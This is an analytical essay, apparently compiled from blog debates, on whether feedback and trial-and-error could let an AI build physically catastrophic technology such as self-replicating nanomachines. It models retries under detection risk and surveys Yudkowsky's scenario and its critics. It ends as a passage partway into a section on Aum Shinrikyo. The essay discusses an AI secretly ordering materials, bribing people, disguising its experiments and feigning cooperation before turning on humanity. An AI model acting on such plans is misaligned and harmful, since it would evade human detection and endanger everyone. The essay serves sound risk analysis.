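# Closed-loop adaptation versus open-loop prediction in AI plans for physical harm

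## Acting with feedback and acting on a fixed plan

In open-loop control, an actor works out the whole sequence of actions beforehand and then performs it without changing it. In closed-loop control, also called feedback control, the actor observes the result of each action and uses it to choose the next. The distinction comes from control engineering, which is used in thermostats, autopilots and power grids. It also underlies a disagreement about how much an artificial intelligence (AI) system would have to know in advance to cause a catastrophe in the physical world.

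Some arguments that an AI could cause physical harm assume a great deal of foresight, as in the long-running scenario where an AI designs a new kind of nanotechnology that works the first time anyone builds it. Sceptics object that the behaviour of untested technology is too hard to predict, even for a very intelligent system, so the plan would fail. One reply is that the AI could get by with a much rougher understanding if it tried something, saw what went wrong and corrected it, as human engineers do. Sceptics answer that every trial takes time, leaves traces and may be noticed, so an AI that learns by trial gives people chances to stop it that a flawless first attempt would not.

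Part of this disagreement is mathematical. Control theory gives an exact account of how far feedback can compensate for ignorance, and a simple probability model shows when the added exposure cancels the benefit.

### Open loop and closed loop

The textbook chapter *Introduction to Control Systems* uses an electric toaster as its example of an open-loop system. The toaster heats for the time set on the dial, whether the bread is thick, frozen or already brown. The chapter's example of a closed-loop system is a person steering a car, who watches where the car is on the road and adjusts the wheel. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to a control textbook by Karl Åström and Richard Murray, defines a closed loop as two systems that influence each other, and says that breaking this cycle opens the loop. The toaster is open loop in this sense because the state of the bread has no effect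 on how the toaster heats it.

A feedback step is one round of acting, observing the result and adjusting the next action. A one-shot plan is one that has to work the first time it is tried in the world. Many real activities mix the two. Somebody who burns a slice of toast and turns the dial down for the next one is running a closed loop from slice to slice, although the toaster browns each slice in open loop. It is therefore more useful to ask at which points a result can still change what happens next than to ask whether a plan "uses feedback".

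The same terms apply to current AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the settings in which developers train and test these agents. It defines both modes in terms of the agent's policy, π, which gives the probability of each possible action *aₜ* at time *t*. An open-loop policy is π(*aₜ* | *o₀*), where every action depends only on the first observation, *o₀*. A closed-loop policy is π(*aₜ* | *hₜ*), where *hₜ* is the whole history of observations and actions so far. The survey's open-loop examples include HuggingGPT, which plans a complete sequence of tasks from the user's initial request. Its closed-loop examples include Mobile-Bench, where an agent operates phone apps and revises its next move after each change on the screen. Li and colleagues attribute the same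 weakness to conventional training on fixed datasets, where a small early error accumulates because the data doesn't change in response.

Some writers go further and treat feedback as the core of what an agent is. Alex Flint, in *Feedback is central to agency*, describes an agent as a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of its own behaviour, in a way that moves the surrounding system towards some target across a wide variety of environments. Flint separates three levels with a self-driving car:

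- A car with every turn programmed in advance can follow one precisely known route and nothing else.
- A car that edges left whenever another vehicle comes too close on the right adapts by fixed rules, much as a thermostat does.
- A car that simulates many possible manoeuvres, picks the best, drives for a few seconds and then looks again has two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop improves the plan and the outer loop moves the car.

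Flint's inner loop matters a good deal for arguments about catastrophe because it is a form of rehearsal, which means testing a plan on a copy or simulation of the target before acting on the target itself. An AI system could run an enormous number of feedback steps in simulation without affecting anything outside its computer. But those steps correct the plan only against the simulation. Where the simulation is wrong about the world, more steps refine the plan towards the wrong answer, and the finished plan is still open loop with respect to the world. Rehearsal therefore requires a faithful copy of the target instead of a prediction of it, and that copy may be easier or harder to get depending on the target.

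Flint also points out that adaptive behaviour does not require an inner loop. As far as anyone knows, a tree runs no internal search, yet it regrows a lost limb, grows less where something blocks its sunlight, and shifts its roots when its water source moves. It is close to a pure example of a system that reaches a target without foresight, although it has years to do so and nobody is trying to stop it.

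### Why feedback tolerates a poor model

The basic result fits in one line of algebra. Suppose a machine has to hold its output *y* at a target *r*. A controller measures the gap between them, *r* − *y*, and drives the machine in proportion to it. Let *L*, the loop gain, stand for how strongly the controller and the machine together respond to a gap. When the system settles,

*y* = *L*(*r* − *y*), and therefore *y*/*r* = *L*/(1 + *L*).

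With *L* = 100, the output settles at 100/101, or 99.0% of the target. If the designer misjudged the machine, or the machine has aged, and *L* is really 80, the output settles at 80/81, or 98.8%. A 20% error in *L* therefore changes the output by about 0.25%.

An open-loop system does not correct for error. The designer calculates which setting should produce the target output and leaves it fixed. If the machine responds 20% more weakly than the designer expected, the output falls 20% below the target.

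This tolerance requires far more gain than the job itself would, and the closed-loop output always sits slightly short of the target (by 1% when *L* = 100). The engineer Harold Black deliberately accepted these drawbacks at Bell Telephone Laboratories, because long-distance calls passed through many amplifiers in a row and the small drifts of each one added up. *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers* (Black, 1934) describes building an amplifier with about 40 decibels more gain than necessary, then feeding part of the output back to the input to remove the excess. In his notation the amplification with feedback is μ/(1 − μβ), where μ is the gain of the amplifier and β is the gain of the feedback path. Setting *L* = −μβ gives the formula above, apart from a fixed scale factor.

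Black found that when the supply voltage rose from 240 to 260 volts, the gain of the feedback amplifier changed by less than 0.01 decibels, or roughly 0.1% in signal voltage. A conventional amplifier of comparable size would have changed by about 0.7 decibels, or roughly 8%. A field trial at Morristown, New Jersey, ran seventy of the feedback amplifiers in a row. If seventy conventional amplifiers had all drifted the same way by 0.7 decibels, the total drift would have been 49 decibels, which changes the voltage by a factor of about 280. For the feedback amplifiers, the total would have stayed below 0.7 decibels.

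The blog post *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) extends this reasoning from circuits to plans in general. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself.) The post compares open-loop planning to driving with closed eyes. It argues that such planning is "generally impossible over many steps" because the world is uncertain and errors compound exponentially, and that all realistic policies are therefore closed-loop.

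The argument is plainly right for driving but too strong as a general statement, because a fixed plan's chance of success depends on how many steps it has and how reliable each one is. If each step works 99% of the time, a ten-step plan succeeds in 90% of cases, but a hundred-step plan succeeds in only 37%. Short fixed plans made of well-understood steps, such as those for making toast, are common and work well enough. A long fixed plan requires very good knowledge of every step, and such knowledge is scarcest for untested technology.

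For many motion tasks, control theorists can also prove that a feedback controller will reach its goal despite any disturbance within known bounds, even a hostile one. Some such disturbance will typically defeat a plan that uses no sensors. These proofs assume that the route is already known and the controller only has to keep to it, as a driver keeps to an existing road. An actor trying to make a technology work for the first time may not know whether a route exists, which makes the task closer to search than to steering. Feedback also helps with search, but search may take hundreds of attempts where steering takes small corrections, and the number of attempts matters a great deal when other people are watching.

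One policy proposal in the AI safety field would limit feedback as a safety measure by restricting AI systems that can modify their own behaviour without a human in the loop. An open-loop system cannot improve itself using feedback on its own performance, so someone else, such as a human, has to improve it, which gives the human a chance to exercise judgement. Critics reply that the proposal makes systems safer only by making them much less capable. They add that closed-loop optimisers already run factories, aircraft and heating systems, where engineers set hard limits on how fast and how far the controller may change anything. The criticism has become stronger over time, because an AI agent that reads the result of each command before issuing the next is already a closed-loop system, and much of its usefulness comes from that feedback.

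### What feedback needs

Feedback reduces the knowledge an actor needs, but the actor must still know roughly which correction helps. The loop gain in the formula above can be wrong by a fifth with hardly any effect, but only because every correction still pushes in the right direction. If the controls worked backwards and the driver did not know, each correction would make the error larger, and faster corrections would bring the crash sooner. With unfamiliar technology, the right direction is sometimes obvious, as when a part is too long and needs cutting. At other times a trial fails for any of many possible reasons, which require different remedies.

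Feedback also requires that the actor can see the result and measure it accurately. Black noted that when the loop gain is large, the amplification depends almost entirely on the feedback path and hardly at all on the amplifier. The same holds for any feedback system. A thermostat whose thermometer reads two degrees low will keep the room two degrees too warm, and more gain won't correct the error because the controller responds to the reading. An actor that relies on feedback needs to know less about the machine but has to measure the outcome. That is often a good trade-off, but a poor one when the outcome happens where the actor has no instruments or takes months to appear.

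Feedback is also limited by how quickly corrections can be made. Stein (2003), in a lecture on feedback in dangerous machines, demonstrated this limit by balancing sticks upright. He could easily balance a long stick, but a shorter one was more difficult and a very short one was impossible. Shorter sticks are harder because the tilt of a falling stick grows exponentially at a rate of √(*g*/ℓ), where *g* is the acceleration of gravity and ℓ is the stick's length. The tilt multiplies by about 2.7 every third of a second for a one-metre stick, and every tenth of a second for a ten-centimetre stick. A human can make good corrections only up to about two cycles a second.

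Stein derived a limit on how well any controller can do in this situation. If *q* is the rate at which the system runs away and Ω is the highest frequency at which the controller still responds accurately, the loop must multiply disturbances by at least exp(π*q*/Ω) at some frequency in its working range. With Ω at 12.5 radians a second, the middle of the range that Stein assumed for a person, this factor is 2.2 for the metre stick and 12 for the ten-centimetre one. Only faster hardware or a slower process can lower this minimum, so a cleverer control method does not help.

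Delay can also make a correction harmful. In a shower with a long pipe, a person turns the tap towards hot, feels no change, and turns it further before the scalding water arrives. The equivalent in amplifiers is "singing", a self-sustaining oscillation that occurs when the returning signal arrives in step with the incoming one. Black found the required control of timing "far from a simple proposition", since it had to hold well outside the frequencies the amplifier was meant to carry. Stein named the 1989 crash of a Gripen fighter prototype and the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident as catastrophes for which control systems bore some traceable responsibility.

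Lastly, the actor must be able to repeat the step, because feedback can only correct the next attempt. An irreversible step is one that nobody can repeat or undo if it fails, such as a launch or the use of the only sample of a material. The actor can still observe the failure and may learn from it for another plan, but cannot continue this one.

### Evidence, detection and interdiction

Unlike balancing a stick, carrying out a plan to cause harm involves opponents, and the counter-reply to the feedback argument depends on what those opponents can see and do.

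Evidence is a trace an action leaves, whether or not anyone notices it. An order for equipment leaves an invoice, a failed test leaves broken apparatus, and a computer command may leave a line in a log. Detection is noticing an action or its traces and recognising what they mean. Interdiction is stopping the plan before it causes harm.

The sceptics' point that trials "leave traces" shows only that there will be evidence. For their objection to work, the evidence has to lead to detection, and detection to interdiction, while the plan is still running. A log entry may sit unread for years. An employee may notice broken apparatus but take it for an ordinary accident and so fail to detect the plan. An investigator may understand the plan but lack the authority to intervene, or may understand it too late.

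The probabilities multiply. Suppose every trial leaves evidence, someone recognises its meaning one time in five, and that recognition leads to action in time one time in four. The chance of stopping the plan at any given trial is then 1 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%.

Defenders can also be seen as running a closed loop, in which they observe and interpret events and act to push them back towards safety. Like any closed loop, theirs fails when they can't see the results, when the right correction is unclear, or when the process moves faster than they can respond. If a plan's feedback steps take minutes, defenders who meet once a week will probably respond too late. If each step takes months, because something has to grow or be shipped, they have far more time. The pace of the attacker's trials therefore matters about as much as their number.

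### An illustrative model of retries under observation

A small probability model combines the benefit of retries with the drawback of exposure. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real plan.

Suppose a plan has *n* = 10 steps, all of which must work, and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *p* = 0.9. A fixed plan allows one attempt at each step. If nobody is watching, it succeeds with probability *pⁿ* = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

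Now let the actor see whether a step worked and try again if it did not. Each attempt, successful or not, carries a chance *d* that someone detects it and stops the plan. An attempt has three possible outcomes:

- It works and nobody stops the plan, with chance *p*(1 − *d*), and the actor goes on to the next step.
- It fails and nobody stops the plan, with chance (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), and the actor tries the same step again.
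- Someone stops the plan, with chance *d*.

The chances of first succeeding on the first attempt, the second, the third and so on form a geometric series. Their sum is the chance of getting through one step, *p*(1 − *d*) / [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]. The chance of getting through the whole plan is that sum raised to the power *n*.

| Chance *d* of being stopped at each attempt | Fixed plan, nobody watching | Fixed plan, watched at the same rate | Plan with retries |
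|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

Retrying does much better than a fixed plan that nobody watches when detection is rare, and worse when detection is common. The two do equally well at *d* = (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*), which is about 0.09. So far this supports the counter-reply, because an actor with a one-in-ten chance of being stopped at each attempt would do better to fix the plan in advance.

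That comparison, however, assumes that a fixed plan goes undetected, and most of the result depends on this assumption. The actions in a fixed plan also leave evidence. If defenders notice them at the same rate, *d* = 0.05, the plan has to succeed and escape notice ten times in a row. The probability of that is 0.21, compared with 0.57 for the plan with retries. Under equal exposure, the plan with retries is more likely to succeed for any value of *d* below 1, because it can continue after a failure that nobody has noticed, while the fixed plan stops at its first failure either way.

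Retries add little exposure by themselves. With *p* = 0.9 and nobody interfering, ten steps take about eleven attempts on average, roughly one more than under a fixed plan. The objection from detection therefore depends on how much more visible the trials and observation are than the bare actions of a fixed plan. They might be more visible because someone who needs to see results has to place instruments, stay in contact or return to the site, and a failed trial can be more conspicuous than a successful one. If the fixed plan runs a 5% risk of detection at each step, the risk per attempt with retries has to reach about 13% before feedback loses its advantage. Whether observation raises exposure that much depends on the particular plan.

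The dispute also depends on *p*, which represents the actor's foresight. If *p* is 0.5, a fixed plan of ten steps succeeds about once in a thousand times. With retries and *d* = 0.05, the plan succeeds 37% of the time, slightly more often than an unwatched fixed plan by an actor who is right nine times out of ten. In this range, the claim that feedback reduces the need for foresight holds up well. But if *p* is 0.99, an unwatched fixed plan succeeds 90% of the time, and a detection chance of only 1% per attempt is enough to make retrying the worse choice.

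The odds are different for a step that requires search, where perhaps one attempt in a hundred works because nobody knows the method yet. If each attempt also carries a 1% chance that defenders will end the plan, the actor has only about an even chance of finding the method first. A plan with several such steps would very probably fail. The counter-reply is therefore much stronger against an AI that has to discover a technology by trial in the open than against one that is correcting small errors in a technology it mostly understands.

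The model leaves out several things that could change the result in either direction. Its actor repeats a failed step with the same chance of success, which is the weakest form of feedback. An actor that learned from its failures would do better than the table shows. But the model also treats each attempt as a fresh start for the defenders. In practice evidence accumulates, and a tenth odd purchase may make the previous nine look suspicious, so *d* rises as the trials go on. The model also lets the actor retry forever without using up time or materials.

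It also assumes that every step allows a second attempt. Suppose one of the ten steps is irreversible and has a 0.5 chance of working. The whole plan then has at most a 0.5 chance of success, even if the other nine steps are certain to work and nobody is watching. With retries on the other nine at *d* = 0.01, the overall chance is about 0.45. Feedback from earlier steps can raise that limit only by improving the odds of the irreversible step itself, for instance by serving as rehearsal for it. The actor has only one attempt at that step, so it needs the foresight or the faithful copy that feedback made unnecessary for the other steps.

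## The argument over untested nanotechnology

The best-known one-shot plan in this debate comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.) Nikita Sokolsky (2022) quotes the passage in a reply titled *Contra EY*. In this plan, an AI gets access to the internet and orders custom-made biological molecules from commercial suppliers. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know about the plan to combine them. The mixture forms a primitive molecular-scale factory, which builds more capable machines. Those machines multiply, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment.

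Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model" because he expects a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to find something better. As he describes it, the plan is open loop. He mentions no prototype, failed batch or second order, so the design has to be right before anyone makes a part. He cites AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program, as evidence that so much foresight is possible. In 2020 it predicted the shapes of proteins from their sequences much more accurately than any earlier method.

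### Thirty years of human hands

Sokolsky objects that the scenario rests on an unstated assumption that an AI can skip the trial and error that human inventors need. He grants that Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and that Moderna had a first batch of its COVID-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. But those teams were extending technologies with decades of experience behind them. He lists much longer intervals for technologies with little to build on, such as 27 years from the Wright brothers' first work to a mass-manufactured aeroplane, and 36 years from the first synthetic mRNA to a mass-manufactured mRNA vaccine. An AI would also need people to carry out its experiments, and he predicts that it would take at least 30 years for robots to replace people in its supply chain.

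The historical intervals only weakly support that number. Most of them run until a product succeeded commercially, so they include years of waiting for buyers, materials and money. Sokolsky's 40 years for the atomic bomb start with Einstein's work on relativity, but physicists discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, less than seven years before Hiroshima. One commenter similarly objects that the submarine gets 63 years on the list even though there was little pressure to develop it for much of that time.

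The argument that factories need human hands is stronger because it rests on how long physical work takes. A user called anonymousaisafety, whom Sokolsky quotes, points out that no existing factory can switch to a new product by software alone. People have to adjust the machines, load the materials, move half-finished goods between lines and test the results. Even a chip plant with the right equipment needs about 14 to 24 weeks to turn raw materials into finished chips. If developing a new machine took ten successive 14-week rounds of making and testing, the work would take about two years and eight months, however fast the AI worked between rounds. With one-week rounds, it would take ten weeks.

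By the same arithmetic, 30 years is long enough for more than a hundred consecutive 14-week rounds. Sokolsky gives no reason to expect that many. AI also depends slightly less on people to carry out experiments than it did when he wrote, now that GPT-5 has directed rounds of experiments in an automated biology laboratory.

His estimate also concerns an AI that wants to go on existing once humans are gone. He notes that even a pencil requires a supply chain that employs millions of people. He considers separately an AI that does not care about its own survival, and argues that anything it could do is either already possible for humans or would require the same decades of research. That humans could already do some of these things is not very reassuring, since few of the people capable of them want to do them.

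Humanity still loses in Sokolsky's own forecast. The AI spends decades running experiments with human consent, supposedly to raise living standards, and turns on people once it no longer needs them. The experiments leave plenty of evidence, but everyone misinterprets it, so nobody detects the plan.

### Whether the data already exist

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* (2023) makes a related objection about information. An intelligent system can learn more from less data, but it cannot learn from no data. Nobody has measured how the parts of a new kind of nanomachine behave, so the AI would have to work with top-tier laboratories, build prototypes and get detailed reports of how they failed. The post takes up four counterarguments:

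- Some complicated machines do work the first time. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board and reasonably expect the first copy to run. The post replies that engineers have already studied every chip on the board in isolation, and that nanomachines have no such well-understood components.
- The AI could simulate everything, since physicists know the relevant laws. The post accepts that the laws are known but replies that nobody can apply them exactly to a large system. In practice, scientists use approximate models and check them against experiments.
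- The AI could start from living cells, which already copy themselves. It would then have to make the cells communicate with one another and with the AI, which the post regards as a monumental research task in its own right.
- The AI could hide the true nature of its experiments. The post replies that most of what it needs to learn is specific to nanomachines, so experiments on unrelated subjects would not supply it.

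The reply about hidden experiments shows only that the AI could not conceal the subject of its research. It might still conceal the purpose, for instance by presenting the work as medicine. An onlooker would then see experiments on molecular machines and have no particular reason for alarm.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this kind of reasoning would have failed in 2008. He says people told him then that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. He considered predicting protein folding the hardest step toward nanotechnology, and argued only that a superintelligence could solve special cases chosen for their predictability. AlphaFold 2, which is nowhere near superintelligent, later predicted the structures of natural proteins in general. He argues that anyone reasoning as the post does would have called that impossible too.

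AlphaFold 2's success is a good reason not to call a prediction problem unsolvable just because it looks complicated, but it is weaker evidence that an AI can manage without experiments. DeepMind trained the program on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over several decades. It needed no new experiment for each protein because other people had already done so many and published the results. No comparable collection exists for artificial nanomachines. Other commenters add that AlphaFold 2 marks some of its own predictions as unreliable, and that knowing a protein's shape is far from sufficient for knowing what it does among other molecules.

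Yudkowsky's point about chosen cases still holds despite this criticism. A scientist trying to understand nature has to work with whatever proteins evolution produced, whereas a designer can discard every candidate that is hard to predict. The main question is therefore whether existing data cover enough easy cases to build something dangerous. One commenter thinks that a mind making far fewer errors than humans could combine many weak clues to reach near-certainty. The post's writer replies that some information is missing from the existing data. Physicists had to build accelerators to learn how matter behaves at high energies because they could not learn this from noise in other measurements.

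### Avoiding the need for exact prediction

Several people in the comments accept that perfect prediction is out of reach and ask how much of it the AI would really need.

One commenter under Sokolsky's post gives the example of three bodies moving under gravity, whose motion is so sensitive to starting conditions that nobody can predict it far ahead. The commenter advises against relying on such systems over long periods unless small adjustments are possible. Colliding pool balls show why adjustments help. If each collision multiplied an error by ten, an error of a billionth of a metre would grow to ten metres after ten collisions, and any fixed plan would fail. A player who could nudge the ball after every collision would only have to correct one tenfold increase at a time.

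Eric Drexler, the engineer who first championed molecular nanotechnology, recommends wide margins. A commenter on *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* quotes his book *Radical Abundance*, in which he observes that engineers built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them. To find the strength of a particular steel, engineers look it up in a table or pull on a sample until it breaks, rather than calculating it from the laws of physics. They then make the structure stronger than they calculate it needs to be, so that flaws and miscalculations do no harm. Drexler adds that water in a pipe swirls unpredictably, but the tap still delivers water reliably because the swirling stays within bounds.

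A margin can replace much exact knowledge. If the force needed to break a chemical bond varied by 5% for complicated reasons, a machine that always pulled 10% harder than average would work without anyone calculating the variation. But the designer has to know that the variation is 5% and not 50%. In Drexler's own examples, such knowledge came from testing, since somebody had to break steel samples to fill the tables. The post's writer similarly replies that reliable design patterns exist, but that finding them took a lot of experimenting, as with the first reliable transistors. For new molecular machinery, somebody would have to make the molecules and test them.

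Another commenter under Sokolsky's post agrees that an AI would need lots of trial and error to develop a major new technology, but doubts that it would be as slow as humans, and expects it to be significantly faster if humans cooperate. If it needs secrecy, the commenter writes, "that might be a big constraint". A commenter under the post *We will be around in 30 years* puts more weight on secrecy. Yudkowsky warns that humans must get the design of a superintelligence right on their first critical try, and this commenter replies that the AI has the same problem, because it has to run many physical experiments undetected.

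I find this the most useful of the middle positions for deciding when the detection objection applies... 

An AI whose experiments people welcome can retry with almost no risk of being stopped. If it has to hide, it risks being stopped when discovered, and it also gets feedback more slowly because it lacks the staff, equipment and honest reports that make experiments quick.

### Replacing experiments with thought

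In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page of its online supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, gives the fullest answer to the objection that experiments are slow. It first concedes part of the objection. Suppose a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them spent riding to and from the shop on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 1 hour 12 minutes, which is only 2.5 times quicker. No vehicle can make the trip more than three times quicker, because the shopping still takes an hour. Similarly, faster thinking does not by itself shorten the wait for experimental results. The page then argues that thinking can also be used to reduce the waiting, and lists six ways to do so, which amount to better prediction, faster feedback and hedging across possibilities.

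Better prediction means realising that earlier observations already contain the answer. The supplement's example is AI that learns to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation. Such rehearsal works where the simulation is accurate, as it often is for the movement of solid limbs. Prediction has also succeeded decades ahead. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI admits that it picked favourable examples. Tsiolkovsky had also shown only that such a rocket was possible, and engineers then spent decades building rockets and learning from the ones that failed.

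The supplement's main example of prediction is general relativity. It says that Einstein's theory was not tested on new data for eight years, until the photographs of a solar eclipse in 1919, but that careful thinkers did not need to wait because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The supplement is right about Mercury. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein's calculation of November 1915 accounted for the difference.

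The eight-year figure is more problematic. The 1919 eclipse came only three and a half years after the finished theory, so a count of eight has to begin in 1911, when Einstein published an earlier prediction of how far the sun bends starlight. That prediction was half the correct value. A German expedition planned to test it at the eclipse of August 1914, but the outbreak of war prevented a measurement that would have contradicted it. Einstein later corrected the error himself by further thought, as one would expect from the supplement. But an exceptionally good reasoner had the wrong number for four years, and a one-shot plan that depended on it would have failed.

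Four of the supplement's suggestions would speed up feedback. An AI could look for a quicker test that is just as reliable, run many cheap but less reliable tests in parallel, combine several tests and untangle the results, or build equipment that performs experiments faster. All four are standard practice in human laboratories, so there is little doubt that they work. Each still requires somebody to act on the world and observe the result, so none removes the need for experiments. Parallel tests help least when one result determines what to try next, because ten tests that depend on each other take ten rounds no matter how many can be run at once.

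According to the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, planners expected the Human Genome Project to take fifteen years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with improved methods. An AI might have found those methods sooner. But the human researchers spent about a decade developing them, and they worked in public with government money. A project in hiding could do neither.

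The supplement uses space probes as its example of what people do when experiments are expensive. Software engineers release programs that don't quite work and then fix them, whereas the builders of a probe take great care to get it right beforehand and equip it with general-purpose instruments that they can control from Earth. This shows that people can make a complicated machine work on its first flight. But the builders rehearse on the real hardware before launch by shaking the probe, freezing it and running it in a vacuum chamber, and the remote controls let them correct mistakes afterwards. Even so, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software reported thrust in imperial units and another's was written for metric ones, a mistake that involved no misunderstanding of the physics.

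The supplement suggests that an AI could hedge by designing a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right, and so skip the test. It cites the GPS satellites, which it says carried one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. The actual arrangement was slightly different. A forerunner of the GPS satellites, launched in 1977, carried a relativity correction that engineers could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about three weeks, saw the clock run fast by almost exactly the predicted amount, and then switched it on. The hedge let them launch before everyone agreed, but they used a measurement to choose the setting.

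Hedging also gets harder as unknowns accumulate. Ten guesses for one unknown give a device ten cases to cope with, but ten guesses for each of three unknowns that affect each other give it a thousand. Hedging only helps if the true values are among the guesses.

### What happened when physicists tried

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) takes the most detailed look at the technology itself. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, took the title from Yudkowsky's phrase for the machines in his scenario. titotal did not find the phrase in the scientific literature, but did find a research programme that resembled the idea. From the early 2000s, the Nanofactory Collaboration hoped to build diamond-like structures a few atoms at a time, using mechanical force to put each piece in place. It expected to have programmable assembly running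 in parallel by 2023 and commercial factories by 2030.

Nearly all of the group's work was theory and computer simulation. One paper that titotal describes simulated tools meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and leave them there. The better of the two designs failed four times out of five. A later paper, using a simulation it described as more advanced, reported that the same design worked every time. titotal found that result strange, and a commenter suggested a physical reason why it might be right, but only an experiment could have settled the question.

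The only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, never got far enough to try. Moriarty told titotal that ten months of work on diamond had produced only a few poorly resolved images of the surface. Without clear images, the team could not have told whether an attempt had worked, so it had no usable feedback to guide the next one. It adapted, as closed-loop researchers do, by switching to silicon, where imaging was easier and mechanical control of atoms proved much more successful.

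titotal guesses that at the current rate such factories are at least 60 years away, if they are possible at all. AI would speed up the work, but people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed, while a high-quality simulation can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. If an AI did attempt it, titotal thinks people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping it, provided they bothered to look.

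Commenters questioned how much of this applies to a superintelligence. One argued that the relevant question is whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem in a few years, and that the pace of a small, underfunded human group is weak evidence about that. Another noted that days or weeks per simulation would not be an obstacle for a patient AI that nobody was watching. Both points are reasonable, but they mostly concern the thinking involved. The Nottingham team's difficulty was with an instrument, which an AI would have to improve before it could learn anything from the surface.

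Commenters also disagreed about what follows if this particular mechanism fails. One compared Yudkowsky to somebody who says that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode, hears from an expert that the boilers are fine, and then says it will hit a sandbar instead. The ship might still sink, but listeners should believe the prediction somewhat less. Others replied that the boilers were only an illustration, and that the real claim was about a very capable saboteur. Yudkowsky offered nanotechnology as a concrete example of what intelligence could achieve, so doubts about it should weaken his argument somewhat, but they are only weak evidence against plans that use entirely different means.

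Epoch AI suggests that, instead of trading intuitions, researchers choose one technology, state how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control, and then estimate how long development would take. The organisation could think of only one public example of this, on energy production. So far, the confident answers on both sides about nanotechnology rest on very little work of this kind.

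### Two nuclear weapons

At least one devastating technology worked the first time anyone used it. The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb on 6 August 1945 without having tested that design in full, because its scientists were confident enough in it to go ahead. They were less sure of a different design, which they had tested three weeks earlier in the New Mexico desert.

This counts against any claim that a new technology can never work without a full trial, but it gives less support to a plan made from thought alone. The Manhattan Project had spent years measuring the materials and testing components, so the bomb was untested only as a whole. The bomb resembled the circuit board in the 2023 post, whose parts engineers already understand. The project also had a government's money and wartime powers of secrecy, and Soviet spies still found out about it but could not stop it.

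The Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954 yielded 15 megatons, two and a half times the roughly 6 megatons its designers had predicted. The United States had been testing nuclear weapons for nearly nine years by then and had some of the best physicists in the world, but the designers had overlooked a contribution to the yield. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone.

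Bravo shows a limit of Drexler's margins. A margin protects against a known quantity being somewhat larger or smaller than expected, but it gives much less protection against an effect the designer has left out, because nothing indicates how wide the margin should be. The error at Bikini made the explosion larger, however, and an attacker who only needs a minimum amount of destruction could tolerate that. Fewer errors would be tolerable in a machine that has to assemble and copy itself, since most would stop it from working.

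### AI-designed proteins in their first test

Protein design offers a more direct measure of foresight, because researchers can count how many AI-designed molecules work the first time a laboratory makes them. Success rates reported in 2025 were far higher than those of earlier methods. Chai Discovery, which develops AI for drug design, used its model Chai-2 to design antibodies, a major class of medicines, without any laboratory results for the task at hand. The company reported testing up to 20 designs against each of 52 targets. About 16% of the designs were hits, meaning they attached to their intended target, and half of the targets had at least one hit. For smaller and simpler proteins, Chai reported a hit rate of 68%. An academic team reported success rates between 10% and 100%, depending on the target, for its design program BindCraft.

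Attaching to a target is an early step in developing a medicine, and a molecule that does so may still fail later. Even at this step, the better-informed guesses at an antibody are wrong about five times out of six. The AI also benefits from the decades of published protein structures that made AlphaFold 2 possible.

Failures also cluster by target, so trying several designs from the same model is a weaker hedge than trying the same number of independent guesses. If every design had an independent 16% chance of success, 20 designs per target would give at least one hit for about 97% of targets. The actual figure was half. The failures probably cluster because whatever the model gets wrong about a difficult target spoils most of its designs for that target.

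These numbers can also be used to estimate how much feedback helps. All the successful designs were for half of the targets, and about one in three designs for that half worked. Suppose a device needed ten parts, each as difficult as one of those targets. An AI that designed each part once and tested nothing would get all ten right about once in 90,000 attempts. If a laboratory could test the parts separately, the AI would need about thirty tests on average. This calculation assumes that parts that work alone will also work together, and that the AI can tell beforehand which problems belong to the more tractable half.

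## Aum Shinrikyo's failed trials, 1990 to 1995

Nobody knows how a long, secret programme of trials by an AI would go, but a religious group, Aum Shinrikyo, ran a similar one in Japan from 1990 to 1995. The group had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and millions of dollars to spend on weapons. It repeatedly tried to kill large numbers of people. Its biological attacks apparently harmed nobody, but its attacks with the nerve agent sarin killed more than twenty people.

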